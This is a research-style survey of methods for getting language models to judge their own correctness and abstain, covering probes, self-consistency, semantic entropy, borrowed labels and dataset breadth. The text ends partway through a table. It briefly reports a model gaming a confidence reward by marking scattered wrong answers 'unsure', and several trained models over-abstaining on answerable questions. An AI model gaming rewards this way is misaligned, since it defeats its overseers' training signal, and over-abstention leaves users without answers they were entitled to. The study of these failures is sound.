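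Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions. On 80 of them, both are right or both are wrong. Two predictors estimate which questions A got right, one from A's hidden states and the other from B's. The invented numbers show how many of each predictor's estimates are correct.

| Predictor | Same result (80 questions) | Different results (20 questions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A's hidden states | 64 | 11 | 75 |
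| Uses B's hidden states | 65 | 10 | 75 |

On the 20 questions where the models differ, the predictor using A's states is right 55% of the time, while the other predictor is guessing. If the other predictor gets just one more question right among the remaining 80, the two tie overall, and the tie alone would suggest that A has no private information.

Ashuach and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on hidden states from the end of each question, before the model answered. Each probe predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. The questions came from three factual sets and two mathematics sets. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

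Across all questions, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' results. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a retrained probe could have predicted the other model's result and reversed it.

On the factual questions, the model's own states now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they gave no advantage on mathematics. The paper reports the factual advantage as about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. AUROC itself mostly rose by between 0.015 and 0.034.

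That is a small gain on questions where prediction is already poor. Judging from the paper's figures, probes on a model's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.58 on the factual disagreements, compared with around 0.75 on TriviaQA as a whole. Those figures are averages over the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Picking the best layer for each probe widened the advantage to as much as 0.08, but the AUROC stayed below 0.6. So the private information seems to be real, but it probably won't settle many of the cases on which models differ.

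The advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through, and then grew, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. Much of the remaining signal is available to any model. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the TriviaQA questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept 75% of their margin over chance. An obscure name is probably obscure to most models. In mathematics, difficulty may depend mainly on the structure of the problem, which another model can detect just as well.

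Ashuach and colleagues used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in their main experiments. They added Qwen3 32B as a check, and it had a similar advantage on two of the three factual sets and none on the third.

It is also somewhat unclear what a probe on a model's own states detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled answers from four models and asked each model whether it believed its own answer. Lu then looked at cases where the model confidently accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained on correctness labels in mathematics were tested on questions about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to rank the accepted wrong answers above the rejected right ones. Lu chose these cases to separate belief from correctness, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur. But the results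 suggest that the signal that transfers to a new domain may be the model's opinion of its answer, which doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong.

### Training a model on another model's labels

Predicting whether another model's answer is correct is easier than teaching a model to abstain, because the general predictor can read the finished answer, while a model trained to say "I don't know" often has to decide from the question alone. Without the answer, the general predictor's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU fell from 0.890 to 0.781.

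Training a predictor leaves the target model unchanged, so a wrong label can only distort a confidence score, whereas fine-tuning on the same label changes the model's answers. If another model supplied the labels, some questions unfamiliar to the target model will be paired with factual answers, which teaches the model to guess, as Kang and colleagues found. Some familiar questions will be paired with "I don't know", which teaches it to abstain too often.

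Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stick to What You Know* how much the answers in a training set can matter. They split the responses in a general instruction dataset into claims and tested whether Qwen3 4B could recall each one before fine-tuning. They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 abstentions, but varied the share of factual claims that the model already knew. They tested the fine-tuned models by asking for biographies of 500 people.

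| Known claims in training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 39% |

All three models had seen the same number of abstentions, but only the one trained on known claims abstained often. Training on answers from a model that knows more could therefore undo much of the effect of the "I don't know" examples. However, the model trained only on known claims also wrote fewer supported claims in total than the one trained on half known claims. The result comes from one small model, and the number of claims per training response also varied somewhat.

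Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on TriviaQA three times, once with abstention labels based on its own answers, once with labels based on Mistral 7B's answers, and once with labels based on Baichuan 2 7B's. The table shows how often each version declined the test questions, which the researchers divided into known and unknown according to Llama's own answers.

| Source of labels | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined | Cheng and colleagues' main score |
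|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 43% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 61% | 69% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 97% | 81% | 62% |

With Baichuan's labels, the model scored below the 67% it reached with only a prompt allowing "I don't know". Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs its own labels. But the label sets from other models also contained many more "I don't know" labels, which would make a model decline more often even if those labels were on the right questions.

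For all three sources of labels, the odds of declining an unknown question were about 7 times the odds of declining a known one. By this measure, the borrowed labels made the model abstain more often without making it worse at choosing which questions to decline. A builder could sample the target model on a few hundred questions to estimate how often it doesn't know the answer, then adjust the borrowed labels to match that rate. Cheng and colleagues did not try this, and they tested the borrowed labels only on TriviaQA, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of labels affects transfer to other domains.

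Labels from other models seem good enough for training a separate predictor that filters a model's answers, especially if the builder can grade a small sample from each new domain. At an error rate of 5%, Xiao and colleagues' general predictor allowed 30% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama 3 70B's own confidence. Labels from other models may also work for mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found no private advantage, though they tested probes rather than abstention training.

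The case for using a model's own labels is stronger when teaching it to abstain on factual questions. If two models' labels agree on 80% of questions, a fifth of the borrowed labels will be wrong for the target model. These errors all fall on questions where the two models' knowledge differs, and a general sense of difficulty is least useful on those questions.

Borrowed labels are also poor at catching errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* provoked such errors with altered prompts, for example by putting wrong answers to other questions before the test question. Depending on the prompt, the models wrongly answered 4% to 24% of the questions they knew. Among questions that both models in a pair knew, both wrongly answered only 10% to 36% of those that at least one got wrong. Classifiers trained on a model's own errors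 detected them better than classifiers trained on generic right and wrong answers.

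## Using internal confidence signals as training targets

Correctness labels require known answers, which may be scarce in a new subject even when questions are plentiful. An internal confidence signal measures the model's own certainty, so it needs only the questions. It might also transfer better, because a model's answers to the same question can vary when it is unsure, whether the subject is contract law or football. Its accuracy on football questions, by contrast, is a poor guide to its accuracy on law.

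### Four measures of certainty

The simplest signal is self-consistency. The model gives a main answer, usually by picking the most likely word at every step, and then *k* more answers with some randomness:

self-consistency = (sampled answers that agree with the main answer) / *k*

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread. It sorts *M* answers into groups that mean the same thing, with *n*<sub>i</sub> answers in group *i*:

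semantic entropy = −Σ (*n*<sub>i</sub>/*M*) log(*n*<sub>i</sub>/*M*)

Semantic entropy is zero when all of a model's sampled answers to a question mean the same thing, and it rises as their meanings vary more. A second language model groups the answers by checking whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. A version of R-Tuning that did not use reference answers compared exact wording, so it would have counted these two as different answers.

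The table shows both measures for four invented sets of ten answers, using natural logarithms and assuming the main answer belongs to the largest group.

| Ten sampled answers | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 | 0 |
| Six the same, four agreeing on something else | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Six the same, four all different | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

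Multiple-choice questions need no sampling, because one can read off the probability *p*<sub>j</sub> that the model gives to each of the *m* options. The concentration of these probabilities is

concentration = 1 − *H*/log *m*, where *H* = −Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> log *p*<sub>j</sub>

This is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model puts everything on one of them.

The last signal comes from a probe. A linear probe divides the space of hidden states into a side where it predicts a right answer and a side where it predicts a wrong one. If **x** is the hidden state for a question, and **w** and *b* are the weights the probe has learned, the distance from the boundary is

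*d* = |**w**·**x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖

A large distance means the probe's prediction is confident. The probe needs graded answers for training, but it can then label any number of ungraded questions.

### Learning self-consistency before correctness

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested self-consistency as a training target on an unusually large scale. Its dataset, HonestyBench, combines ten existing sets of factual questions with short free-form answers. Five supply 567,647 training questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, ParaRel, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which, like HotpotQA, requires combining several facts. The other five supply 32,805 test questions from sources not used in training. For each question, the model under study gave a main answer and 20 sampled ones. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged which samples agreed with the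 main answer and which were correct.

The training method, EliCal, has two stages:

1. The model learns to predict its self-consistency on all of the training questions. This stage uses no right answers.
2. Starting from there, it learns to predict the share of its answers that are right, using as few as 1,000 graded questions.

Both stages minimise the average of (*ĉ* − *c*)², where *ĉ* is the predicted confidence and *c* the target. Ni and colleagues froze the model's own weights and trained a small set of added weights that output a confidence score before the model answers. This protects the quality of the answers, but it also means the model itself never outputs "I don't know", and another part of the system has to act on the score.

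The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | New questions from the training datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (agreement among 20 samples) | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Self-consistency only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Self-consistency, then 1,000 correctness labels | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| All correctness labels only | 0.862 | 0.858 |
| Self-consistency, then all correctness labels | 0.865 | 0.858 |

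Training on self-consistency alone taught the model to predict, in a single pass, roughly how much 20 sampled answers would agree. Training on a thousand correctness labels alone worked better than this on the new datasets. Combining the two came within 0.013 of the result from more than 560,000 labels, which makes the combination useful to a builder with few right answers.

It is less clear that self-consistency caused the gain. The combined version trained on over 560,000 questions in its first stage, while the version with labels alone trained on only 1,000, so the gain might come from the self-consistency signal or from practice on so many more questions. Limiting the first stage to the same 1,000 questions would help separate the two explanations, but Ni and colleagues did not report that comparison. They did find that the first stage worked better with more questions, though with diminishing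 returns. In practice, a developer can have both the signal and the extra questions, because self-consistency is easy enough to collect on this scale.

When both versions had all the correctness labels, they also had the same questions, and the version that had first learned self-consistency lost its advantage on the new datasets. It stayed ahead only on MMLU, whose multiple-choice exam questions differ from the training questions in subject, source and format. The MMLU result is the study's best evidence that the self-consistency signal itself helps transfer, but it isn't conclusive, because that version had also gone through every training question twice, once for each target.

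The five new datasets are a milder test because, like the training sets, they have free-form questions drawn mostly from Wikipedia. The averages also depend heavily on PopQA and SQuAD, which contain three quarters of the test questions, because Ni and colleagues weighted each dataset by its size. With equal weights, the AUROC would be 0.71 for self-consistency alone, 0.73 for 1,000 labels alone, and 0.82 for both. On WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions, self-consistency alone beat 1,000 labels alone by about 0.05.

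Correctness labels mattered more for calibration than for ranking. A model trained only on self-consistency inherits any overconfidence in its target, and the amount varies by dataset. Its ECE was 0.03 on TriviaQA but 0.31 on SQuAD, so the same level of agreement meant very different chances of being right. Across the new datasets, ECE averaged 0.24 with self-consistency alone, 0.12 with 1,000 labels alone and 0.06 with both. None of those labels came from the new datasets, so here calibration carried over to new sources.

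The training targets don't have to be precise. With two sampled answers per question, EliCal's AUROC on the new datasets was 0.848, slightly higher than with 20. Agreement between two answers is a poor guide to any single question, and using it directly as the confidence score gave an AUROC of only 0.656, but the noise apparently averages out across half a million training questions. Developers can therefore sample fewer answers per question and train on more questions.

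The pattern held for the other models, though less strongly for Llama. The table shows AUROC on the new datasets.

| Model | 20 samples, no training | Self-consistency only | 1,000 labels only | Both | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

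For Llama, EliCal was only about 0.02 better than sampling 20 answers with no training, but it needs much less compute to run.

### What carries over when a model learns to predict its accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026) suggests why self-consistency might help most on distant questions. In it, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MedMCQA (medical exams) and a generated set of arithmetic problems. The training target was the probability that the model gave to the right option, so the models were trained on correctness and not on consistency.

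The researchers then asked whether the trained confidence more closely followed the model's true accuracy or the concentration of its answer probabilities. These usually rise together, but when a model settles on a wrong option, its concentration is high and its accuracy is low. For example, if a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, one of them right, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its concentration is 0.88. If it gave 25% to every option, its accuracy would be 0.25 and its concentration would be 0.

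All the tests used topics held out of training. On medical topics such as ophthalmology, the confidence of Qwen3.5 9B had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was the higher of the two, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for concentration, probably because the arithmetic topics were much more alike. The test problems involved multiplying by a one-digit number, and the training set included adding one-digit numbers and multiplying by two-digit ones.

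Testing each trained model on the other datasets supported this explanation. The table shows confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with concentration, averaged over the ten models. A positive number means that confidence was more correlated with accuracy than with concentration.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
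| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All three subjects | −0.13 |

The same trend appeared among individual questions. The less a test question resembled its nearest training questions, the closer the model's confidence was to concentration.

Yax and colleagues compare this to two ways a student can judge their own ability. Noticing that they feel unsure works in any exam, but remembering that they usually fail chemistry helps only in chemistry. Likewise, a model can use concentration on every question, but its record of successes and failures covers only familiar topics. The models' confidence came to follow concentration early in training, before they learned this record. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, later training brought their confidence closer to accuracy on the training questions but not on the new topics.

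The signal that transfers is already present well before the model's last layer, so the predictor does not need to copy the answer probabilities computed there. When the predictor read the middle of the network instead of the last layer, its predictions were less accurate overall, but confidence still followed concentration, and most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

These results suggest that consistency is the part of the training that transfers. Far from the training data, a model trained on correctness labels seems to gain roughly what it could have gained more easily from consistency labels. This is an inference, because Yax and colleagues did not train any model on consistency. They also used only multiple-choice questions, answered without reasoning.

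In HonestyBench, full correctness labels raised Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC on the new datasets from 0.697 to 0.858, which may seem to contradict the MMLU result. Both results could hold if the new datasets in HonestyBench were close enough to the training questions for the model's record to be useful, while MMLU was too far away. Nobody has measured the distances in HonestyBench to check this.

### Confident errors

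A signal based on consistency can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 it always gives the same right answer, on 20 it always gives the same wrong answer, and on the last 20 its answers are scattered and wrong. If the model abstains when its answers are scattered, it skips the last 20 questions and gets 75% of the other 80 right. A stricter threshold can't improve on this, because the remaining right and wrong answers are equally consistent. If each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 3, the model scores 60 − 60 = 0, the same as if it had abstained on every question.

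Post-hoc calibration would correct the confidence on those 80 answers to 75%, which is accurate on average, but it wouldn't show which 20 are wrong.

Yax and colleagues saw this failure in their medical tests. On many questions, Qwen3.5 9B consistently chose the same wrong option, so its true accuracy was close to zero. Its predicted accuracy was often far higher and never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing. They suggest that a model trained on text containing falsehoods may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that there may be no internal difference between the two. Consistent with this, Lu's probes tended to rank wrong answers that the model believed above right answers that it doubted.

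Correctness labels can help when the errors follow a pattern that the training data covers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the HonestyBench training sets, self-consistency alone gave Qwen2.5 7B an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Adding 1,000 correctness labels, spread over all five training sets, raised it to 0.82. The labels presumably taught the model that agreement among its answers means little on questions of that kind. They don't teach it this for entirely new kinds of questions, so catching confident errors there probably requires outside evidence, such as graded answers from the new domain or checks by a more knowledgeable model.

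### Abstention labels from semantic entropy

EliCal produces a confidence score. Other researchers have used internal signals to decide which training questions should get "I don't know" as their response.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this approach by sampling ten answers to each question from Llama 3 8B. If the answers' semantic entropy was above a threshold, the training response was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise it was the model's own usual answer, right or wrong. The method therefore trains the model to repeat its confident errors. It also still relies on some known correct answers, because the researchers chose the threshold using 500 graded questions from the training dataset.

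They trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset, or on a mixture of three, and tested on others. The datasets covered trivia, search queries, biomedicine and Wikipedia. To score a model that gets *C* of *N* questions right and *I* wrong, they used

√((*I*² + (*N* − *C*)²) / (2*N*²))

The table shows average scores on new datasets, where lower is better. A model that never abstains gets a score equal to its error rate, and one that always abstains gets 0.71.

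| Training labels | Answers in full sentences | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| Correctness (R-Tuning) | 0.438 | 0.508 |
| Entropy over exact wording | 0.541 | 0.485 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.473 |

Grouping answers by meaning mattered most for full-sentence answers, which a model can word in many ways. Semantic entropy also beat correctness labels in both columns. But its lead over the untrained model was small for full sentences, and that lead disappeared when a weaker model did the grouping. In some individual tests, the untrained model scored best.

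The advantage did not hold up well in a later test. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, applied the same method to ParaRel and tested the model on trivia, search queries and science exams. After training on semantic entropy, Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers fell from 68% to 24% on TriviaQA and from 65% to 9% on SciQ. Most of the loss came from over-abstention. R-Tuning, which uses correctness labels, did about as badly on TriviaQA.

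### Rewarding confidence that matches agreement

An and Xu's own method uses reinforcement learning. The model gives ten responses to each question, each containing an answer and the word "sure" or "unsure", where "unsure" counts as abstaining. The method then groups the answers by meaning. A response receives the confidence reward if it contains "sure" and its group has at least five members, or if it contains "unsure" and its group has fewer.

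This approach scores each answer separately, whereas semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question. If seven of ten answers agree, the model should have high confidence in those seven and low confidence in the other three.

The model can exploit this reward because it can influence the signal that determines its score. It can earn the full reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". When An and Xu used the confidence reward without a reward for correct answers, the model learned to abstain on almost everything. They therefore added a correctness reward with four times the weight of the confidence reward, but this requires known correct answers again. Self-consistency labels collected before training can't be exploited this way, since the model can't change them afterward.

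The table compares methods trained on ParaRel, using a combined score for answering and declining. An and colleagues later used the same score to evaluate their filtered data. A model that always declines gets zero.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | Qwen2.5 7B: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correctness (R-Tuning) | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
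| Fine-tuning, semantic entropy | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, semantic entropy | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, confidence reward | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both methods use the same learning algorithm. Judging each answer separately added 4 to 12 points on every new dataset. The gain from replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning was often larger, and the choice of signal can't explain it, because both used the same semantic entropy data. The output format also changed, since the fine-tuned models had to decide whether to decline before giving any answer, while the others wrote an answer and then judged it, which took three to four times as long as answering normally.

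On new ParaRel questions, R-Tuning still scored higher than the confidence reward, 79.0 to 74.3 with Llama and 82.7 to 76.6 with Qwen. Testing only on the training dataset would therefore have favored R-Tuning, even though it transferred worse.

### Dropping questions near a probe's boundary

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An et al.) introduces GeoDe, a filter that keeps only the TriviaQA questions farthest from a probe's decision boundary. GeoDe improved results on new sources, more with Llama 3 8B than with Qwen3 8B. Further comparisons help show whether the benefit comes from the internal signal or from removing ambiguous questions. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for Qwen3 8B, with the probe applied to each question before the model answered.

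| Training questions and labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, correctness labels (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Unfiltered, probe labels | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Quarter nearest the boundary, probe labels | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Middle quarter, probe labels | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Farthest quarter, probe labels | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Ten sampled answers all right or all wrong, correctness labels | 76.2 | 60.0 |

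Replacing correctness labels with the probe's labels made little difference by itself. It added 0.7 points on Natural Questions, and An and colleagues found no consistent advantage across their other models and datasets. Choosing clear-cut questions helped more. Filtering by correctness labels alone, in the last row, achieved nearly half of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning on Natural Questions. This filter doesn't use a probe, but it requires ten graded answers per question.

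The filter can also be too strict. Keeping only the farthest 6% of questions lowered the score on Natural Questions to 52.6, well below the unfiltered result, probably because too little training data remained.

The choice of training dataset seems to affect out-of-domain scores more than GeoDe does. With Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning scored 43.5 on Natural Questions and 39.5 on SciQ when An and Xu trained it on ParaRel. When An and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA, it scored 58.7 and 63.5. The two studies graded answers differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but grading alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 15 and 24 points.

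## Choosing how many subjects and datasets to cover

Training on several datasets seems safer than relying on one, because a builder can't know in advance whether a single dataset will transfer as well as TriviaQA did for R-Tuning or as badly as ParaRel did. But grading answers costs money, so on a fixed budget, using more datasets means using fewer examples from each.

Adding datasets could help in two ways. It makes the training set more likely to contain something similar to a user's question, and the model may learn signs of error that apply to questions unlike any in the set. The evidence for the first benefit is much stronger.

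### One dataset or forty-one

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) tested whether one linear probe could tell right answers from wrong ones across many kinds of tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 49 datasets in 17 groups, including trivia, reading comprehension, sentiment analysis and arithmetic. They trained the probe on 41 of these and tested it on the other eight, which covered short factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion.

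The table shows average accuracy on those eight datasets for Llama 2 7B Chat. Guessing would score 50%. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model to judge whether an answer was correct.

| Training data | Probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% | 57% |
| 41 datasets from other groups | 69% | 78% |
| The same, plus similar datasets from the test group | 71% | 76% |
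| The same, plus the test dataset itself | 79% | 85% |

The probe trained on TruthfulQA reached 82% on new TruthfulQA questions but was almost useless on other datasets. Asking the untrained model whether each answer was correct worked better there, at 63%. Training on 41 datasets closed about 60% of the gap between the TruthfulQA probe and one whose training data included the test dataset.

Liu and colleagues then raised the number of training groups from one to 14, and accuracy on new tasks generally rose. When they instead kept all 41 datasets but cut the examples per dataset from up to 800 to 10, accuracy stayed about the same, even though the total fell from up to 32,800 examples to about 410. The method needed more labelled examples than this, because it also used 100 from each dataset to choose which parts of the model the probe should read.

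This is the clearest evidence for breadth over volume, but it comes from linear probes, which need few examples because they are simple. Most of the wrong answers were also multiple-choice options or text written by GPT models, so the probes may have partly learned style. On XSum, a set of news summaries, adding the dataset's own examples to the training data raised the probe's accuracy from 66% to 90%, perhaps because it learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes a false summary. On the three sets of short factual questions, adding similar datasets and the test dataset's own examples raised accuracy by only about 4 points over training on other groups.

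### A study that found little transfer

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had three models of up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, graded the answers, and trained probes to predict which were right. The probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts, but mostly failed to transfer between these datasets and questions about biology or mathematics.

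A probe trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh had an AUROC well below that of a probe trained on the seventh. A more complex probe, with 16 parts that could each specialise, did no better. However, one linear probe trained on all seven datasets came close to matching seven separate probes.

Azizian and colleagues also tried to compensate by choosing an acceptance threshold meant to let through no more than 30% of wrong answers. With the default threshold, probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers on an unseen dataset on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. The most cautious method cut the average to 9%, but it also cut the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%. Because the probes ranked answers poorly, a stricter threshold led to heavy over-abstention.

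The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that probes do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the probes still beat guessing, while Azizian and colleagues emphasise that they fall short of a specialised probe. The later study also used only six training datasets, compared with 41 in the earlier one, so its results don't rule out that much greater breadth would help.

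Liu and colleagues also tested the model on answers written by others, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own. A model that can name the capital of Australia can easily reject "Perth" when given it as an answer, but the wrong answers it produces itself are usually ones it rates as plausible. Abstention depends on detecting the model's own errors, so the more pessimistic results from Azizian and colleagues are the better guide here, and the 69% from Liu and colleagues is probably too high.

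The claim that the directions are orthogonal is weaker than the transfer results. Azizian and colleagues compared probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs. But this measure gives every dimension of the hidden states equal weight, including dimensions that barely vary and so can't affect the probe's ranking. An alternative weights them by how much they vary in the new domain:

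similarity = **u**ᵀΣ**v** / √(**u**ᵀΣ**u** × **v**ᵀΣ**v**)

Here **u** and **v** are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new domain's hidden states. Suppose there are only two dimensions and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, with variance 100 in the first and 1 in the second, the weighted similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, so the two probes would rank answers almost identically.

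*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested both measures on three models and 24 datasets. Weighted cosine similarity explained more than 93% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary version explained between 6% and 72%. A low ordinary cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that two subjects have nothing in common. The weighted version can't replace testing, though, because it requires graded examples from the new domain.

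*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models contain both general and subject-specific signs of truth, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of both. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but were close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data, including those cases, did about as well on each set as the best individual probe.

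That result and the seven-dataset probe are both evidence that one probe can serve many subjects if the training set includes them all. Neither shows that the probe would work on a subject left out of training.

### How few graded examples are enough

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, 2024) varied the number of training examples but not their breadth. They drew about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets and graded six models' answers to them (the models had 7 or 13 billion parameters). They trained a small set of added weights in each model to predict whether its answers were right, and tested the predictions on MMLU. About 1,000 examples were almost as useful as 20,000, and the gains slowed after about 5,000. HonestyBench gave a similar result for models that had first learned self-consistency.

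A thousand examples from 16 datasets averages about 60 per dataset. Kapoor and colleagues did not try taking all 1,000 from one dataset, so their result doesn't show that a narrow set of that size would be enough.

The predictions were about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects, even though the training sample contained almost no social science. These questions share a format and an exam style with the rest of MMLU, so this is an easier test of transfer than moving from trivia to mathematics.

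Transfer between formats depended on the training method. Kapoor and colleagues made an open-ended version of MMLU by removing the answer options, then trained on one version and tested on the other. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder than the reverse. A probe on the unchanged model failed to transfer in that direction, but training the added weights worked well, even outperforming a probe trained directly on open-ended questions. The trained models also gave lower confidence on unanswerable questions than untrained ones.

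Another experiment by Kapoor and colleagues suggests why coverage matters. They replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original labels, so the predictor could learn only which questions the model tended to miss. The predictor still did about as well as the probe, though much worse than the full version. Such training therefore partly teaches the predictor which subjects the model is weak in, and this helps only with subjects similar to those in the training set.

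### Adding a second dataset or a few general features

In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) compared training on one dataset with training on two, using Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They also tried to improve transfer with fewer resources by giving the probe a few features that have the same meaning for any dataset, in addition to the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. For short answers, these features were the average and maximum of two measures of uncertainty about each token (a word or piece of a word): the negative log of its probability, and the entropy of the model's predictions at that point. For multiple-choice questions, they were the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy.

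The table shows AUROC for Llama 2 7B on short-answer questions. TriviaQA tests factual recall, SQuAD tests reading comprehension and Winogrande tests commonsense reasoning. "Other" means a dataset not used for testing in that row.

| Tested on | Better of the other two | Both others | Better of the other two, with general features | Test dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.659 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
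| SQuAD | 0.733 | 0.735 | 0.789 | 0.798 |
| Winogrande | 0.553 | 0.569 | 0.584 | 0.777 |

Across both models and all six datasets, training on two datasets was no better on average than training on the better one alone, but it raised AUROC by about 0.09 over training on the worse one. The second dataset mainly protected against picking the worse one, which is useful when a builder can't tell which is better.

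Adding the general features usually helped more. AUROC rose in 32 of 36 transfer tests, and the four exceptions all involved Llama 2 and SWAG, another commonsense dataset. These features are internal confidence signals, so the result fits Yax and colleagues' finding that confidence on distant questions tends to follow how concentrated the answer probabilities are. But calibration got worse in 30 of the 36 tests, as measured by ECE. Ha and Vo consider these changes negligible, but the results suggest that the features improve ranking without removing the need for post-hoc calibration. Ha and Vo also didn't compare against the general features alone, so we can't tell how much the hidden states contributed on new datasets.

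More varied data doesn't always help either. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested two versions of a lie-detecting probe on 31 models. The original, trained on simple true and false statements, had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements) of 0.84. The other, trained on more varied examples meant to improve transfer, scored 0.81. Lie detection is a different task, but the result is a reason to check whether datasets resemble the intended use, not just how many there are.

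### Abstention trained on one dataset

The studies discussed so far trained models or probes to judge answers. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained abstention directly. It used TimeQA, a set of questions about long passages in which the answer depends on the date, such as who held a post in a given year. Some passages have no answer for the date in question, and the model should then respond "No Answer".

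Zhou and colleagues tested transfer on three datasets that don't focus on dates. SQuAD, like TimeQA, supplies a passage with each question, and about half of the sampled questions had no answer in the passage. For MMLU and HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, they made 12% of the questions unanswerable by removing the right option. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5 models declined after training on the easier half of TimeQA.

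| Model and training | MMLU, unanswerable | MMLU, answerable | SQuAD, unanswerable | SQuAD, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 8% | 6% | 83% | 71% |
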